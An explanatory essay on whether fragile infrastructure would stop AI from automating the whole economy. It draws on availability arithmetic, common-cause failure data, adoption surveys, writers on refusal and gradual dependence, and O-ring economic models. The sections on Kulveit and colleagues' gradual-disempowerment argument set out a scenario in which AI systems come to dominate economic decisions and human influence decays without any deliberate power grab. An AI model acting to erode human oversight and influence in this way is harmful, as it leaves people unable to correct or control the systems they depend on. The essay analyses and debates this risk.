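# Would fragile infrastructure stop AI from automating the whole economy?

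## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Full automation means that machines do all the work needed to produce and maintain an economy's goods and services. Many doubts about forecasts of full automation concern whether artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will ever learn to do every job. A separate objection, about reliability, is that machines might learn every job but still fail too often for a society to depend on them for everything.

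The objection starts from the fact that infrastructure is fragile. Storms and faults bring down power grids, satellites fail, software ships with bugs, owners put off maintenance, and companies that run essential services lose money and close. The more work machines do, the more harm each failure does, because fewer people remain who could do the work by hand. Griffin (2025), a technology columnist, described this worry in *When the cloud crashes*, after a failure at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) crashed banking apps and grounded parts of airline systems. He wrote that once AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) manage trading and infrastructure, a few minutes without a connection could stall fleets of delivery drones or paralyse automated finance. The objection also predicts that people who have lived through enough failures will refuse to hand over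 the remaining work. After a run of outages in November 2026, one man told the Associated Press that many people now realised "how many parts of their lives they've handed over to these systems" (*Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, Los Angeles Times). His remark is evidence of unease, which may or may not turn into refusal.

Those who reject the objection reply that nobody ever faces the choice it describes. A firm automates one task to save money, and a few years later it automates another. This is gradual dependence, which grows through many separate decisions, none of which is a decision to depend entirely. When something breaks, the owners usually repair it and add a backup, because going back to the old way would cost them more. Griffin's column gives a small example. When the AWS failure took Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds offline, the company quickly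 released an "outage mode" that connects to the bed over Bluetooth, rather than making the bed simpler. Griffin himself took the new feature as a sign of how far dependence had already gone, which is also consistent with the facts.

### Three claims in one

The objection bundles together three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One version of the claim is that a fully automated economy could not keep running. This is a claim about engineering, so public opinion has no bearing on it. Evidence for it would have to show failures arriving faster than machines could repair them, or spreading beyond what machines could contain. Showing that outages would happen is not enough, because an economy that lost four days a year to them would be frustrating to live in but would still run.

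Another version of the claim is that full automation would not pay beyond some point. The machines could keep everything going, but the last few workers would cost less than the failures that follow from replacing them, or less than the engineering needed to prevent those failures. Testing this version requires comparing the wages saved with the losses from outages and the price of added reliability. AWS's *Availability*, a guide for the company's customers, warns that higher availability targets require testing against exhaustive failure scenarios, automated recovery from every kind of failure and slower release of new features, and that fewer suppliers can meet the standard. These demands make it plausible that costs rise with reliability, but AWS doesn't estimate whether they would ever exceed the savings from automation.

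The remaining claim is that people or governments would refuse full automation even if it worked and was profitable. The most relevant evidence is behaviour, especially withdrawal, which means a lasting reduction in the use of a technology after failures and does not include a pause or an added backup. Surveys and experiments help where no record of behaviour exists, though people do not always act on what they tell pollsters. People can refuse a cheap, reliable system for reasons that have little to do with its failure rate, and an unreliable system can spread because it is cheap.

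The word "stop" also needs defining. In the strongest sense, it means that fragility would permanently leave some share of the work to people. Anyone defending that claim has to explain why engineers could never reduce the failures enough, or why people would keep refusing to automate however reliable the infrastructure became. In a weaker sense, it means that fragility would only delay full automation. A twenty-year delay from outages would make a forecast with a specific date wrong, but full automation could still happen eventually, as other forecasts predict without giving a date.

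The third possibility is automation with manual fallback, in which people, skills, paper, cash or older equipment are kept ready to do the work when the automated system fails. Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, recommended something close to this after the 2026 outages. He told Anadolu Agency, in a report that Daily Sabah carried, that the goal should be "systems that keep operating safely when AI or software fails", and his recommended measures included manual fallbacks and human oversight of safety-critical decisions. This arrangement doesn't fully match either side's position. Suppose a country automated its power stations and kept a tenth of the former operators in training for emergencies. Nine in ten of those jobs would be gone, which is most of what the forecasters predicted, but the economy would still require some human labour and so would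 not meet the strict definition of full automation.

### Dependence

Dependence here means how much would stop if a system failed and nobody could do its work another way. This differs from how often people use the system. An office may consult a chatbot all day and lose little when it goes down. A hospital may hardly use its backup generator for years, then depend on it completely during a power cut.

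Software engineers make a similar distinction between hard and soft dependencies. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* explains that a program cannot function without its hard dependencies but can tolerate losing a soft one for some time. Manual fallback turns a hard dependency into a soft one for as long as the people involved remember how to do the job.

### The arithmetic of availability

Availability is the share of time in which a system works. It depends on how often the system fails and how long each repair takes:

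availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to recover)

In AWS's example, a system that fails every 150 days and takes an hour to repair is available 99.97% of the time. Its owner can raise its availability by making failures rarer or repairs quicker.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a system with 99.9% availability is down for about 8.8 of them. Designers choose the target to suit the job, and AWS lists 99.9% as typical for internal office tools and 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year, for cash machines. The percentage doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A system that stops for a minute and a half every day has the same availability as one that stops once a year for almost nine hours, but only the longer outage would make people switch to paper forms.

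When several independent systems must all work, their availabilities multiply. Ten systems at 99.9% are all up 0.999¹⁰ of the time, or about 99.0%, which leaves about 87 hours of downtime a year. When either of two independent systems is enough, the fractions of time they are down multiply. Two systems at 99% are each down for about 88 hours a year, but both are down at once for only 1% of 1% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

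| Arrangement | Downtime per year |
|---|---|
| One system at 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Ten independent systems at 99.9%, all of them necessary | about 87 hours |
| One system at 99% | about 88 hours |
| Two independent systems at 99%, either one sufficient | about 53 minutes |
| The same two, with a tenth of each one's downtime from a shared cause | at least 8.8 hours |

A count of fragile parts proves little about whether a machine economy could run. If an economy needed a thousand independent systems, each working 99.9% of the time, all at once and with no slack, it would work for little more than a third of the year. Real economies contain far more than a thousand such systems and do not behave like this, because warehouses hold stock, batteries hold charge and most customers can wait an hour. In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues at Google (2017) call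 a highly available software service with more than a thousand independent critical dependencies "clearly unrealistic". They say a typical service has about five to ten, each of which should be roughly ten times as reliable as the service itself. The case for fragility therefore needs evidence that the dependencies are hard, and that faults are shared between systems or spread from one to another.

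### Shared faults, spreading faults and hidden ones

The last row of the table shows why sharing matters so much. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several systems at once, including those meant to back each other up. If a tenth of each system's downtime comes from such a fault, the pair is down together for at least a tenth of 1% of the year. That is 8.8 hours, compared with 53 minutes if the failures were independent. Adding a third or fourth copy with the same weakness would not bring the figure below 8.8 hours. Safety engineers in the nuclear, rail and process industries call the shared fraction the beta factor and commonly estimate it by scoring a plant's design and working practices against a checklist.

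Treynor and colleagues write that the correlation between copies "is never zero". Three copies of a data store at 99.9% would in theory reach nine nines (99.9999999%). In practice they fall far short of that, though they still do much better than one copy. Treynor and colleagues add that distance is an unreliable protection, and that two different systems in nearby places may be safer than the same system in two distant ones. The advice also applies to organisations. Daily Sabah reported experts' warnings that a firm's backups and alternative suppliers may share the underlying vulnerability of the service they are supposed to replace.

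The best long record of such faults comes from nuclear power, where nine countries pool their data. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events, of which 173 disabled every redundant component at once. Any one group of similar components has an event of some kind about once in a hundred years. Shared faults are therefore rare, but they still happen in an industry that works hard to prevent them. The dominant causes of the complete failures were human actions in design or operation, followed by manufacturing deficiencies. Automation might reduce slips during maintenance, but a flawed procedure that a single program repeats at every plant is itself a shared cause. The database provides little evidence on this so far because it contains only ten events in digital control equipment. Five of the ten were complete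 failures, a worrying proportion but from a very small sample.

A cascading failure spreads because the load of a failed part moves to the parts that remain. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service in which one copy fails from overload and its work shifts to the other copies, making each of them more likely to fail. This can happen even when the parts share no flaw, if they have too little spare capacity.

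A latent defect is a fault already present in a system that does no harm until particular conditions arise. Microsoft traced part of its November 2026 outage to one. The safety researcher Richard Cook argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain a changing mixture of latent defects, and that catastrophe requires several small failures to combine. His account gives some support to each side, because a long run without accidents is weak evidence that a system is sound, but defences block most sequences of failures before they do damage. Cook credits much of that protection to practitioners, the people who work with the system, and full automation would remove them.

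How useful people are in an emergency depends heavily on the time available. Treynor and colleagues work through the example of a service with a 99.99% availability target, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. After they subtract the outages that its dependencies will cause, about 17 minutes remain for each outage of its own. Detection takes two of those minutes and a human responder needs five to begin investigating, which leaves ten for the repair. They advise automating the switch to a backup, because the service has probably missed its target by the time a person comes online. Manual fallback can work for outages that last hours or days, but when only minutes are available, making a service more reliable means removing people from the response.

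The same engineers doubt that most users would notice the last improvements in reliability, because laptops, home wifi and the power grid fail often enough to hide the difference between 99.99% and 100%. They make exceptions for systems such as pacemakers and antilock brakes. If they are right, machines only need to fail less often than whatever else stands between the user and the service to avoid being refused.

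### How far firms have automated

Firms are a long way from full automation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of American businesses using AI ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Older figures from the same survey are not comparable because the Census Bureau used to ask about AI in producing goods or services, and since November 2025 it has asked about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

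Measured AI adoption also depends on whether a survey asks firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms that had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work.

How extensively firms use AI is a better guide to automation than how many firms use it, and so far their use is limited. In the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which covers November 2025 to January 2026, 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Two thirds use it only to help workers with their tasks, and 2% of firms report AI-related job cuts.

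More recent figures come from a Goldman Sachs survey of August 2026, which covered 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses, who are probably keener on new tools than most. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of them use AI, but only 18% of those users have fully integrated it into their core operations, and 84% have seen no change in their workforce because of it. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 18% use agentic AI, the kind that comes closest to doing a job unaided.

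These surveys measure AI use but not dependence, which is how much of a firm's work would halt if its AI failed. Headcounts may also be a poor guide to dependence. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, a trade-press survey from October 2026, small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. A firm that skips a hire lays nobody off, but it has one fewer person who could do the work by hand.

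## Written arguments for refusal and for gradual dependence

Novelists, political theorists and AI researchers have argued since the nineteenth century that many small decisions, like a firm's choice to skip a hire because of AI, add up to a dependence nobody chose. The opposing argument, that people would see the danger and refuse, is usually made only in parts. The version below is reconstructed from writers who each defend one part.

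### The refusal argument

1. Complex automated systems will sometimes fail, however carefully engineers build them.
2. Each failure does more harm as dependence grows.
3. People notice this harm and connect it with their dependence.
4. When they notice, they can still stop automating or turn back, at a price they are willing to pay.

If all four premises hold, people will keep doing some of the work themselves. But the premises about noticing and turning back have to be true at the same time. Early on, the old ways of working still exist but failures are mild, and by the time failures become severe, the old ways may be gone. The refusal argument works only if there is a period in between when failures are bad enough to alarm people and turning back is still practical.

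The best-known argument that failures are unavoidable comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published *Normal Accidents* in 1984. He argued that small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident in any system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another with so little slack that nobody has time to halt a disturbance. An extra safety device can make matters worse by adding complexity. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the design, and he did not claim that they were frequent. He wanted societies to give up nuclear power but to tolerate and improve air travel and chemical plants. His theory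 therefore supports the premise that failures will happen but does not predict how often, and people's willingness to live with a technology surely depends on how often it fails.

David Manheim makes the stronger claim in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that fragility grows as technology develops. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could borrow from its neighbours in a bad year. A modern farm needs satellites, chip factories and remote servers, and it may lose control of its irrigation when the servers go down. Its neighbours use the same services, so they fail together. Carmakers discovered such a dependence in 2011, when the tsunami in Japan shut the one factory that supplied pigment to all their metallic paint suppliers.

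Manheim suggests that if development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He says he would be proved wrong if engineers found technologies that made every critical system more robust as well as more efficient, if society became rich enough for spare capacity to cost almost nothing, or if faults became easy to find in advance. He concedes that computer networks are already an exception, because their designers planned for faults. These exceptions are a problem for his argument when it is applied to full automation, because machines able to do all the work could presumably also look for faults and build spare capacity cheaply, unless competition used up the extra resources first.

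*A Rubicon*, a 2018 essay by the computer-security specialist Daniel Geer, is the clearest source for the premise that harm rises with dependence. Geer writes that "the wellspring of risk is dependence" and that total risk always rises with total dependence. Dependence also passes along chains, so a shop that has never used a cloud provider may still depend on one through its bank. He adds that software systems can usually fail for a shared reason, but manual methods seldom do. Spare copies of the same software do not protect against an attacker, who can break them all in the same way.

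Geer treats the link between risk and dependence almost as an axiom, but expected harm depends on both how often failures happen and how bad each one is. If dependence doubles while failures become four times rarer, expected harm halves, even though the worst day becomes twice as bad. The argument for refusal therefore holds only if people react more to the worst day than to the average.

Geer recommends keeping an analog alternative in constant use so that it remains a working manual fallback. His example is cash. By his account, Massachusetts was then the only American state that required merchants to accept it. He argues that keeping the remaining non-digital methods is cheap because society has already paid for them, while rebuilding them after years of neglect would cost more than any government could raise.

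In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe organisations that already notice AI's errors and hold back from using it. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and the spread of those products, which they argue is slow wherever errors can do serious harm. For example, a commercial tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate to its developer but missed about two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it. They expect safety-critical work to adopt AI over decades and human jobs to shift towards directing and supervising it. Their evidence supports a delay better than a permanent refusal, because when hospitals distrust a tool for its errors, its maker has a reason to reduce them.

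### Would people notice?

Geer and Manheim give the strongest support to the premises about failure and harm, yet both doubt that people would react in time. In Geer's account, engineers fix the known causes after each failure, so the next one takes longer to arrive. Meanwhile, people come to believe the system is safe and depend on it more. Manheim reaches a similar conclusion by looking at firms, which invest enough in reliability to make failures rare but not enough to prevent them. When a failure does come, it hits a larger and more tightly connected system.

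Geer's historical parallel is the potato in Ireland, which helped the population to double in sixty years before the famine. People saw the benefit for decades, but the danger of relying on one crop became clear only with the famine. If he is right, repairs support the argument that fragile infrastructure would not stop full automation more strongly than its proponents usually claim, because repairs both keep a technology in use and remove the small, frequent failures that might have warned people about a large one.

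In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. When the music develops faults and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain to a committee, but after a while they get used to each defect. Then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, breaks down too, and nobody alive understands the Machine well enough to repair it. The authorities have already abolished the respirators that people once wore to visit the surface, which were the only fallback.

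Forster's story suggests that people may notice harm without resisting it, because they compare each defect with yesterday's service and never with the service their grandparents had. The story is fiction, so it cannot show how real people would behave. Forster also assumes that automated repair would decay, whereas forecasters such as Ajeya Cotra discuss AI systems that could maintain themselves.

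### Could they still turn back?

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains the classic statement of gradual dependence and also tells the story of a refusal. A scholar in the imaginary country of the title warns that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and that people already need machines so badly that they would suffer terribly without them. His readers believe him and destroy every machine that has come into use in the previous 271 years. They act on a prediction that machines will replace them, without any breakdown to prompt them. A satire is limited evidence, but the plot suggests that an argument could lead people to refuse machines before any disaster did.

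The version of the dependence argument that technologists know best comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy condemned the crimes but could not dismiss the reasoning. Kaczynski supposed that people would accept more and more of the machines' decisions because those decisions brought better results than their own. Eventually the systems would become too complex for people to run, and "turning them off would amount to suicide".

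In the passage, each handover to machines is sensible when it happens, and nobody is deceived. The passage is an argument against the premise that people can turn back, but it covers only a sudden and total shutdown. A society could instead remove machines from a few tasks at a time and train people as it went. This would be expensive but not suicidal, and the expense would depend on how much capacity to do the work without machines had survived.

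The political theorist Langdon Winner explained in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) why that expense tends to rise. A large technical system needs suppliers, trained staff and suitable laws, and society reorganises itself to provide them. Organisations then adjust their goals to fit the equipment they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. By the time anyone asks whether to keep the system, much of society depends on it. Winner proposed deliberately disconnecting some technologies for a limited time to find out what depended on them and whether anyone wanted them back.

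Manheim adds practical reasons why it is hard to return to an older system. Owners scrap old equipment, and techniques disappear when the workers who know them leave. Old software often won't run on new machines, and the old machines are hard to make again because their production lines are gone. Engineers may also discover a hidden fault only when the last safe version is four or five versions back and other systems have been built on each later one.

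Workers can lose their skills while still on the job. Geer cites the journalist William Langewiesche, who studied the 2009 crash of an Air France jet and described a spiral in which automation weakens pilots' abilities and their weaker performance then justifies more automation. Geer also cites a trade magazine's proposal to make crews fly a minimum number of take-offs and landings by hand every six months. An airline could do this, so losing human skill as a fallback is not inevitable. But the airline would have to keep paying for practice that seems unnecessary on most days, and its competitors might not.

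### Competition

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, write about the loss of human influence and say little about outages. But their economic argument explains why someone who saw the danger clearly might automate anyway.

The argument for gradual dependence starts from the present economy, in which consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output and labour receives about 60% of that output. Businesses serve human wants largely because they need people as workers and customers. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people moved into more complex work. AI might do that work better than people too, which would leave them with no other work to move into.

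Several pressures then push firms to replace people. A company that insists on close human oversight decides more slowly than a rival that lets AI decide. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for machines. Finally, workers stop learning, and firms stop teaching, skills that they expect machines to acquire. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It may be the most important of these pressures for reliability, because the number of people who could take over if the machines failed starts to fall before the machines are ready to replace them.

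As wages shrink, households lose purchasing power, and AI systems make more of the decisions about spending and investment. In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but have little influence over the economy. In the severe one, they can no longer afford land or energy, and markets may stop maintaining the infrastructure people need to survive. According to the refusal argument, fragile infrastructure would prevent full automation, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a way in which automation could come first and that infrastructure could decay afterwards.

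Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, also think that competition will lead to full automation, but they welcome it. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion because their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that many people on social media criticized Besiroglu when he announced the company.

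Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whatever anyone wants. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for instance, independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. They accept that societies sometimes reject a technology, but only when a good substitute exists. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, so many states built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues don't consider human cloning a true refusal, because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage.

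They put full automation in the same class as nuclear weapons. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argue that a country that held back would fall far behind the others. They thus directly dispute the premise that people can reject full automation without unacceptable consequences.

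The essay does not discuss outages, but its own test allows that people may be able to refuse full automation if something almost as productive is available. An economy that automated nearly everything but kept a small reserve of trained workers for emergencies might meet that test. On this reasoning, refusing all automation would be ruinous, but refusing the last few per cent might reduce output only slightly. The comparison with nuclear weapons fits refusing all automation much better than it fits keeping a small reserve.

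In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point rebuttal of Barnett and colleagues, Luke Drago objects that their theory cannot be proved wrong, because they can dismiss as unimportant any technology that people have declined. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Renewable energy became competitive because governments and investors supported it for years while fossil fuels were cheaper. Drago thinks that demand from workers could likewise pay for AI that assists people rather than replacing them. But he warns that this demand is strongest while ordinary people still earn and spend, and that the market for such tools may never develop if too many lose their jobs first.

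The renewable energy example is the stronger of the two, because it shows people going against the market's immediate incentives. That took years of public spending before it paid off, and a society that wanted to keep manual fallback would have to do the same.

A bank whose payment system keeps failing will lose customers to a more reliable bank, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that markets often punish companies that release unsafe products. But competition works poorly against faults that firms share. When one fault stops every bank at once, customers have no better bank to switch to, and a bank that paid for a fallback has had higher costs in every year without such a failure.

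Suppose, as a made-up example, that a firm can keep trained staff in reserve for 2% of its revenue a year, and that a shared outage every twenty years would otherwise cost it 30% of one year's revenue. Over twenty years the reserve costs 40% of a year's revenue, so the firm does better without it. If the outage also costs the firm's customers the same amount as the firm, the total loss is 60%, and the reserve would have been worth having. Manheim argues more generally that a firm can lose no more than its own existence, however much its collapse harms others, so it will spend less on resilience than society would want. A firm that spent the larger amount alone would be subsidising everyone else.

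### Does gradual dependence need people to be unaware?

Geer reaches a similar conclusion to Kulveit and colleagues, but his argument assumes that people are partly ignorant of their dependence. He argues that nobody can estimate how much society depends on digital systems, so people underestimate it and fail to secure what they underestimate. Good maps of dependence and regular tests would weaken his argument. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues assumes only competition. A manager who had read every work named here might still automate, because otherwise a rival would. People could therefore become gradually dependent on machines despite being uneasy about them, and a survey that found widespread worry would not refute this argument.

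Awareness would matter more if it led to rules that bound everyone. A law requiring every bank to keep a manual fallback, for example, would remove the advantage of dropping it. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that people might notice the problem and still fail to coordinate. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and competing governments have their own reasons not to hold back.

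*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the paper by Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter arguments of its kind but finds no reason in it to expect AI systems to collude against people. It adds that American and Chinese systems seem unlikely to cooperate much, and that cheap copies of AI models should spread ownership widely. The collusion objection does not apply, because Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that their scenario requires no coordinated grab for power. Wide ownership is more relevant, since it would leave more people with income and influence. But it would not remove the pressure to automate, and competition among many owners could increase that pressure.

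*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes, comes closer to the question of refusal. According to the notes, if AI takes all the wages, people will still own the capital and receive its income, although a small minority may receive most of it. A slow process would also give people time to understand the problem and respond, with help from AI. There are few leading countries and companies, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for breaking a deal. This makes cooperation easier to sustain.

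These objections support the premises that people, or at least whoever is in charge, notice and can still choose. The author then gives counterarguments. A deal between two countries might require each to inspect the other's AI systems, and a country might refuse to show a rival its training data and code. Leaders might also adopt beliefs that justify what competition already pushes them to do. The author still thinks coordination would probably succeed, but found the opposing case more convincing than expected.

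In the discussion under the notes, a defender of the paper replied that owning capital protects people only as long as the state enforces their property rights. People would depend more on that enforcement once wages were gone, because a person who loses their savings today can usually still work. Kulveit gave a broader answer in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), complaining that critics keep shifting the problem from one institution to another. They trust the state to protect people from the economy, and when he explains how the state might stop needing its citizens, they trust culture or democratic institutions to control the state.

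Kulveit's answer describes a common-cause failure. Markets, governments and culture all serve people partly because they need people, so if AI removes that need everywhere, these apparent safeguards could weaken together instead of backing each other up. This is a good reason not to count them as independent, but it doesn't show that all three would fail. Neither Kulveit nor his critics measure how strongly each one depends on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues also published the argument as a position paper at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, so it has had some academic scrutiny, but its chain of plausible mechanisms remains untested.

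### Could one large failure create a moment of choice?

Gradual dependence happens because people never face the whole decision at once. A disaster might make them face it, and some supporters of new technology expect one. Geer quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who predicted "an artificial intelligence Three-Mile Island" and wanted plans in place so that the accident would not stop further development. Wanting such plans implies that Work thought a refusal was possible.

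In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper's defender cited the British monarchy as an example of power that faded while its outward forms remained. Britain still collects taxes in the monarch's name, although the monarch now has almost no say over them. Another commenter replied that the process was not smooth. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this. A change that looks gradual from a distance can include several moments when people knew what was at stake and fought over it.

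After a large failure, people can keep a technology out of some tasks only if they have another way to do them, and they can stick to that decision only if competitors do the same or cannot exploit it. A failure that struck several countries at once might make the decision easier to stick to, because no country would gain an immediate lead by continuing to use the technology. But people would still need a fallback that already existed. Geer's advice to keep analog methods in daily use therefore has political as well as practical value, because it would leave people able to refuse the technology after the first disaster large enough to make them want to.

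The most likely decision at such a moment may also be narrower than refusal, such as a temporary pause. In 2002 Microsoft responded to its security problems by holding back new products and rebuilding old ones where necessary, which Geer calls a significant breather. He says that pausing to find and remove existing risks is technically the easiest response to growing dependence but politically the hardest. The pause ended, and the world now depends on Microsoft's software far more than it did then.

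## Economic models of when failure costs stop automation

Competition pushes firms to automate only where it is profitable, and outages make automation less profitable. In the simplest model, a firm automates a job if the yearly saving exceeds the losses it expects from outages. Only losses beyond those from human workers count, because people also fall ill and make mistakes.

### One firm's decision

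In an invented example, a firm can save $2 million a year by automating its order handling. The new system is down for 20 hours a year, and each hour of downtime costs the firm $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so the firm automates and gains a net $1 million a year.

The system is available 99.8% of the time, but its outages cost half of what it saves, because an hour of downtime costs more than two hundred times the roughly $230 saved in an hour of normal operation. High availability therefore isn't enough to show whether automation saves money.

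The firm can also keep a manual fallback, such as a few trained clerks with paper forms, for $0.6 million a year. The clerks prevent 80% of the $1 million expected annual outage loss, or $0.8 million, so the firm keeps them. Then engineers cut the downtime to 10 hours a year, and the expected loss falls to $0.5 million. The clerks prevent only $0.4 million of that, which is less than they cost, so the firm lets them go.

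Some years later the system fails for 200 hours. The failure costs $10 million, or five years of savings, because the clerks were removed when the system became more reliable. With the clerks, it would have cost $2 million.

Even a firm that knew exactly how often long failures happen would let the clerks go. At these prices, they are worth keeping only if the firm expects at least 15 hours of downtime a year. A 200-hour failure every fifty years adds four hours to the yearly average, which brings it to 14. Geer blamed a similar pattern on people's growing confidence in a system that engineers keep repairing, but here the firm would let the clerks go even if its confidence didn't grow.

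| Expected downtime per year | Most profitable choice for this firm |
|---|---|
| Less than 15 hours | Automate without a fallback |
| 15 to 140 hours | Automate and keep the clerks as a fallback |
| More than 140 hours | Leave the work to people |

Without a fallback, the firm would refuse to automate above 40 hours of downtime, but with the clerks in reserve it can accept up to 140 hours. Manual fallback therefore makes automation attractive in cases where it would otherwise be too risky, though it also keeps a few people employed.

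As downtime falls, the firm moves up the table, so unreliability only delays automation here. It would limit automation permanently if engineers could never get downtime below 140 hours, or if the cost of each hour rose as fast as the number of hours fell. The second possibility matters because dependence tends to grow. If ten hours of downtime cost $150,000 each, the clerks would again prevent losses greater than their cost, and the firm would want them back, though by then they might have forgotten how to do the work.

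### Losses that fall on others

Like the firm that faced a shared outage every twenty years, this one has no reason to count other people's losses. Suppose its customers and suppliers together also lose $50,000 for every hour of downtime. If everyone's losses are counted, the clerks are worth keeping when downtime exceeds 7.5 hours a year. But the firm keeps them only if downtime exceeds 15 hours, so it would let them go if downtime were ten hours a year.

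The customers and suppliers could offer to pay for the clerks, but each would prefer the others to pay, and few can check whether a supplier's emergency plan would work. A law that made the firm compensate them would change its decision.

Such a law would not save the original jobs, because even with the clerks in reserve and ten hours of downtime, automation leaves the firm and everyone around it a combined $1.2 million a year better off. Leaving the work to people would be better overall only if outsiders lost more than $650,000 an hour, which is thirteen times the firm's own loss. Some services may be that critical, but for most, outsiders' losses are a reason to require a fallback and only weakly support rejecting automation.

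### Chains of tasks

A failure can also ruin work that other people and machines have already done well. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of such chains and named it after the component whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each task has a quality q, which is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when a particular worker does the task. The qualities multiply:

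expected output = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Here n is the number of tasks, k is the amount of capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. Ten tasks done at 99% quality preserve about 90% of the possible value, but at 95% quality they preserve only about 60%. Kremer assumes that a firm can't make up for poor quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs don't replace one good one.

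Kremer's formula was written for workers, but it can also describe machines. Suppose a machine does one of ten tasks at 95%, where a worker reaches 99%. If the other nine tasks are also at 99%, a firm that uses the machine loses 3.7% of the maximum output. If the other nine are at 80%, the loss is about 0.5%. Firms that do everything else carefully should therefore be the last to accept an unreliable machine.

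The economist David Autor concluded in 2015 that when automation makes some steps of a process more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). This helps to explain why the last few workers in an automated process might be hard to remove. But it protects them only while they make fewer mistakes than the available machines. Once a machine does the task correctly 99.9% of the time and a person 99%, the most careful firms have the most to gain from replacing the person.

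Kremer also found that firms whose workers make few mistakes choose more complex technologies with more tasks. A chain of 100 tasks that are each 99.9% reliable succeeds about as often as a chain of ten tasks that are each 99% reliable. If engineers made every task ten times less likely to fail, firms could therefore build chains ten times as long and ruin as many products as before. If automation follows this pattern, output would grow and failures would continue at about the same rate.

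The model leaves out the difference between small errors and long outages, which matters to customers who need the product every day. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who takes 5% off the value of every product or one who makes 5% of products worthless. Firms in Kremer's model care only about the average, so they value a machine that is slightly inaccurate every day the same as one that works perfectly but stops for eighteen days a year.

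He also assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if one AI model does all ten tasks. Shared errors would raise a single chain's average success rate. If all ten tasks failed together 1% of the time, the chain would succeed 99% of the time instead of 90%. The drawback is that every firm using that model would fail at the same time.

### Why the last task may stay with a person

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this kind of model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, whose qualities multiply together to determine output. When a machine takes over a task at a given quality, the worker spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks.

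In an invented example, a worker has six hours for three tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 30 percentage points to its quality, up to 100%. If the worker spends two hours on each, each reaches 60% quality, and because the qualities multiply, the product has about 22% of its maximum value. If a machine takes over one task and does it at only 50% quality, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two and raise them to 90%. The product then has about 40% of its maximum value, nearly double the earlier figure, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did.

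A second machine of the same quality would reduce the figure to 25%, so the firm stops at one. If machines improve to 90%, the firm does best with two of them and a person who does the last task perfectly, which gives 81%. Replacing that person too would reduce output to 73%, but the firm will still do so if the person's wage exceeds the value of the lost output.

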